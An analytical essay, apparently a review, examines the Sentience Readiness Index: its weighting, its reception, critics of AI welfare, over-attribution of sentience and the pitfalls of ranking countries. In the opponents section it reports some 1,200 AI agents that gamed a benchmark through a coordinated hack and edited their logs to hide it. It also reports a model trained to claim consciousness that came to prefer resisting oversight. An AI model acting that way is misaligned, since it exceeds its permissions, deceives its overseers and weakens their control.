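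The ranking also changes little with a geometric mean. Its rank correlation with the original is 0.982, and Italy moves the most, from 24th to 29th. The tiers change much more. Calculated from the printed category scores, the number of Partially Prepared jurisdictions would fall from eight to five, with Australia, Canada and France dropping out, and the number of Unprepared ones would rise from two to seven. Rost recommends the tiers as the right level of precision, but he reports only the ranks for this test.

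The finding that no government is well prepared holds under all these checks. Even the extreme weights, which favour the two highest-scoring categories, give the United Kingdom only 58.5 on its printed scores, short of the 60 needed for the next tier, Moderately Prepared. In the runs whose ranges Rost reports, no country scored above 50.4. The models could still have scored every country too low, but the United Kingdom's score would have to be more than 10 points too low for it to belong in that tier. The result is also unsurprising, since hardly any government has tried to prepare.

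The reweighting tests are part of Rost's reply to the objection that the index embeds contested value judgments. Andrea Saltelli, an authority on composite indices, has warned that without rigorous sensitivity analysis their makers can construct them "to tell any story". Rost agrees that every composite index involves normative choices, but says he states his weights, gives his reasons and shows what happens when the weights change. He says his only commitment is that societies should be ready to respond appropriately to credible claims of sentience, and he presents the SRI as one defensible way of measuring that readiness.

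This is a good answer about the weights, but the more important value judgments concern what earns marks. Many of the Tennessee legislators who voted to exclude machines from the definition of a person probably thought they were preparing for the future by settling how courts should treat a company that blames its software. If Foreclosure Status means what its name suggests, a country would lose marks on the SRI for the same law. Rost also concedes that some people might object to readiness itself, because preparing for sentient AI could encourage people to believe in it too soon. Someone with that worry could accept every score in the table as accurate and still see no reason to want higher scores.

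## How researchers and commentators have responded

Very few people have published responses to the index. Two issues of one newsletter mention the SRI, and one comment on the Effective Altruism Forum followed Rost's description of the AWI. None of the three evaluates the method or the scores, and no academic paper appears to have cited either index or used its data.

Rost ended his forum introduction by inviting people to point out possible flaws in SAPAN's thinking. The one person who replied compared SAPAN to Eleos AI, a nonprofit that researches AI welfare, and asked whether the two had been in touch. Rost answered that they complement each other, since Eleos does original research and SAPAN works on policy and law.

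The Digital Minds Newsletter covers research and news on AI systems that might have experiences. Its March 2026 issue, *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, says that The Harder Problem was "previously known as SAPAN" and that its website features the SRI. This is the clearest published statement that the two are one organisation, but it isn't fully independent, because the newsletter thanks Rost among those who contributed to the issue or commented on it. In June, *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, by Will, Mitch and colleagues, described the SRI in two neutral sentences, which covered what it measures and the United Kingdom's lead with 49 out of 100. It did not mention that language models had produced the scores.

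The newsletter's editors include Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, whose survey of specialists Rost cites when arguing for readiness. So the published attention has come from the same small field that the index draws on. Rost also says he presented the SRI in February 2026 at the Sentient Futures Summit, a conference covering animals and digital minds. He says reporters from The Guardian, Semafor and Politico approached his organisation while covering AI welfare and AI-induced psychosis, but doesn't say they asked about the index.

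The index's main finding, that governments have barely prepared, has better support than its individual scores. In *Digital Minds in 2025*, Caviola, Saad and Millership (2026) report that the MIT AI Risk Initiative compared 24 types of AI risk and found that AI welfare had the least governance coverage. They also note that digital minds were missing from the US administration's AI plans, the statement from the Paris AI summit and the UK government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The UK ranks first in the index despite this omission. Caviola and colleagues found one small exception in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, which lists risks to non-human welfare among those to consider when identifying systemic risks.

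### Opponents of AI welfare and AI personhood

Most criticism relevant to the index comes from people writing about other subjects. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AI systems do not feel or suffer, and that treating them as if they might will make them harder to control. He is criticizing Anthropic, which trains its AI model Claude on a document it calls a constitution that describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain.

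Suleyman calls this circular because Claude learns to express uncertainty about its own moral status, and people then take that uncertainty as a sign that it may have an inner life. He is right that such statements are poor evidence, but the SRI does not rely on what AI systems say about themselves. His point may also support some of the preparation Rost wants, because a doctor or judge who did not know how developers train models could easily mistake a chatbot's talk of feelings for proof that it has them.

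He also thinks consciousness is very likely biological, since it probably evolved to help organisms stay alive and language models have no comparable drive. But he grants that the science is unsettled. If consciousness is only very likely to be biological, a government still has some reason to keep the option of reconsidering the question.

His argument about control is harder to answer. Suleyman describes an incident in which roughly 1,200 AI agents, told to maximise a benchmark score, coordinated a hacking attack and edited their logs to hide it. He asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that humans had unfairly imprisoned them. Some experimental evidence supports this worry. According to Will and colleagues, when James Chua and collaborators trained the language model GPT-4.1 to claim that it was conscious, it developed preferences they had not trained into it, such as resisting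 oversight.

Both the incident and the experiment concern how AI systems behave, which depends largely on what developers teach them. A government can set up a committee or train its lawyers without changing any model. The argument applies more directly to legal rights, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio fears could stop people from shutting dangerous systems down. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that rights would instead give AI systems less reason to "go rogue". A country could do well in the SRI's policy category without granting AI systems any legal rights.

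Outright bans on AI personhood conflict with the index more clearly. Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre argue against AI personhood in "The Rights Monster" (November 2026), which is not about the SRI. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, signed by Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among others, demands "No AI Personhood". A government that passed a ban might count as ready by these critics' standards, but it could lose up to 5 points of its SRI total for Foreclosure Status and perhaps another 5 for Legal Definitional Flexibility. Losing 10 points would move any of the eight Partially Prepared jurisdictions down a tier.

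Specialists in digital minds tend to share Rost's dislike of such bans. Will and colleagues report that Caviola and Austin Smith interviewed 29 experts, and that all 27 they asked about American state bills against AI personhood had concerns. Some feared that the bills would prevent beneficial trade between humans and AI systems, or would wrongly settle by law whether AI is conscious. But people who study digital minds for a living are more likely than most to want the question kept open.

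In 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed giving legal personhood to "non-human corporations" run by AI agents. The legal definition would be extremely flexible, but his reasons were commercial and had nothing to do with suffering. Argentina had scored 30 for Policy Environment on the index in December 2025. If the proposal became law, a reviewer would have to decide whether giving companies a new legal form makes a country readier for sentient AI. It probably doesn't, although it would show that the law can recognise new kinds of person.

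### The risk of attributing sentience too readily

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who takes AI welfare seriously argued in 2026, without discussing the index, that the case for precaution with animals does not fully apply to AI. The contributor saw little risk in giving animals too much consideration. But AI systems are spreading through the whole economy and could eventually exist in enormous numbers. If they feel nothing, protecting them might waste resources on the same scale as the suffering that neglect would cause if they did feel. The contributor therefore favoured building capacity over campaigning for particular policies.

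As a refinement, a commenter on the post suggested requiring stronger evidence for protections that are more burdensome and harder to reverse. Weak evidence might justify saving a copy of a model before deleting it, since this takes little effort, but restricting people's control over a dangerous system would need much stronger evidence.

Some evidence suggests that many people already attribute sentience to AI too readily. Rost cites a national survey in which one in five American adults believed that some AI systems are sentient now. Jared Moore and collaborators studied more than 391,000 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, and found that 21.2 percent of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others, urges AI companies to appoint welfare officers,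 but also warns of a possible public backlash against perceived over-attribution.

The SRI mostly measures what the contributor calls capacity-building, as opposed to direct policy. Five of its six categories, which carry 80 percent of the weight, are not about policy. Within the policy category, most of the points appear to reward keeping options open. Only Policy Framework Existence, worth 5 points of the total, seems likely to reward direct policy.

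The AWI focused on governments, so it was probably closer to direct advocacy. The later index fits the contributor's advice much better, whatever Rost's reasons for the change.

Publishing a ranking is a rather high-profile way to build capacity. Most of the experts Caviola and Smith interviewed preferred quiet institution-building to public advocacy, which opponents could dismiss as AI hype. A minister might find a small advisory committee on AI sentience harder to defend if newspapers reported it as an attempt to improve the country's ranking.

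Rost lists the risk that preparation could encourage premature belief in AI sentience as a limitation, but he doesn't answer it. One possible answer is that good preparation includes learning when to be sceptical. A therapist who understands why chatbots talk about feelings should be harder to fool. But Janet Pauketat and collaborators found that describing an AI as "sentient" led people to perceive more of a mind in it, and to give it more moral consideration, than describing it as "autonomous". Their result, summarised in the Digital Minds Newsletter, suggests that official talk of sentience could shift beliefs even when officials take no position. Training professionals could therefore either increase or reduce premature belief, and Rost offers no evidence on its effect.

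### Whether preparation is premature

Rost also answers the objection that governments will have prepared for nothing if sentient AI never exists. He first cites the Collingridge dilemma, arguing that a government that waits for certainty will act too late. He compares the present to the early years of genetic engineering and climate policy, when institutions also lagged behind the science. The comparison is only partly apt, because scientists could already alter genes and measure carbon dioxide, whereas nobody can yet show that a sentient AI is possible.

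His second reply is that much of the capacity would be useful anyway. Flexible institutions and strong research help a country deal with any new technology, and training about AI sentience could help professionals handle other difficult cases involving AI. This is a good reason to build the capacity, but it weakens the index as a measure of readiness for AI sentience in particular, because a capacity that serves many purposes is weaker evidence of readiness for any one of them.

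In Rost's own results, the three categories he regards as most distinctive (Institutional Engagement, Professional Readiness and Public Discourse) average 20.32, while the three that overlap most with general governance average 46.09. Each group carries half the weight, but the general group supplies about 69 percent of the average country's total. A government could therefore look partly prepared mainly because it is well run.

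His third reply is that the index is neutral on AI sentience and is not an assessment of whether preparing for it is desirable. But a scale that runs from Unprepared to Well Prepared implies that preparing is desirable.

Most of the experts Caviola and Smith interviewed thought legislation was premature, because the science is unsettled and legislators might pass rules that are hard to reverse. But they favoured building institutions, which is close to what most of the SRI rewards.

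In practice, a prepared government might have no reliable way to judge the claims it received. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that none of the available tests can settle whether an AI is conscious. Yunze Xiao and collaborators go further, arguing that developers shape both AI systems and their signs of welfare, and that no outside check exists. They conclude that governments should not base rules on welfare scores for AI systems. Their criticism is of scores for AI systems rather than countries, but a sentience committee would have to work with the same evidence. Birch's standard for sentience candidates helps somewhat because it does not require proof, but the committee would still have to decide what evidence is credible.

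### Problems with ranking countries

Other AI readiness rankings give further grounds for caution. In *Are we ready for AI?* (2025), Eduardo Levy Yeyati, an economist at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, compared seven leading indexes, not including the SRI. The average correlation between their scores was only 0.33, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. He had found an average of 0.47 for five of the indexes before adding two newer ones.

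The correlations vary widely around these averages. The Oxford Insights and IMF indexes correlate at 0.93, while Tortoise Media's index of AI capacity and the OECD's broader digital index correlate at 0.05. Levy Yeyati accepts that differences in timing, data and country coverage explain some of this. The indexes also measure different things, from start-ups to social safety nets. But even the innovation and research measures in six of the indexes correlate at only 0.58 on average.

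This further weakens Rost's argument from the Netherlands' different ranks on the Oxford Insights index and the SRI. The SRI differs even more from the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), a later edition of one of the seven, which ranks Italy 2nd and the Netherlands 5th among 135 countries. The SRI ranks them 24th and 19th among 31. Both rankings could be right, because responsible AI and sentience readiness are different subjects. But AI rankings often disagree even when they are meant to measure similar things, so disagreement alone is weak evidence that the SRI measures a separate dimension.

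Levy Yeyati points to five problems: inconsistent definitions, gaps in the data, scores that lag behind events, a single yardstick for very different countries, and political distortion. The first four apply to the SRI to some degree. Rost changed the definition between the AWI and the SRI, his reliance on language models makes gaps in the data likely, and the scores predate both Tennessee's law and Milei's proposal.

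Scoring every country on the same rubric may be unfair to non-Western countries. High-income jurisdictions average 37.35 on the SRI and lower-middle-income ones 22.38, which may partly reflect real differences in research and institutions. But several experts whom Caviola and Smith interviewed for *Digital minds governance* thought China may in some ways be more open than Western countries to considering digital minds. They also called the lack of Chinese and other non-Western perspectives a major gap in the field. A rubric that measures professional guidelines and consciousness research could miss that openness.

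Political distortion is the one problem the SRI has mostly escaped so far. Levy Yeyati warns that governments "invest for the index", publishing strategies or founding showcase institutions to improve their rank. No government appears to have acted on its SRI score, so governments have had little to gain from doing this. If the index became influential, though, some of its points would be easy to earn. For example, a government could try to raise its Institutional Engagement score by announcing a committee on AI sentience without funding it.

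Publishing the assessments without a ranking would reduce that temptation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses 24 countries on six dimensions and 22 indicators, but warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking. Rost could likewise publish his six category scores without totals. This would also avoid presenting an order that might change if the models were run again. He would probably get less attention, since the only results the June newsletter reported were the highest tier reached and the country in first place.
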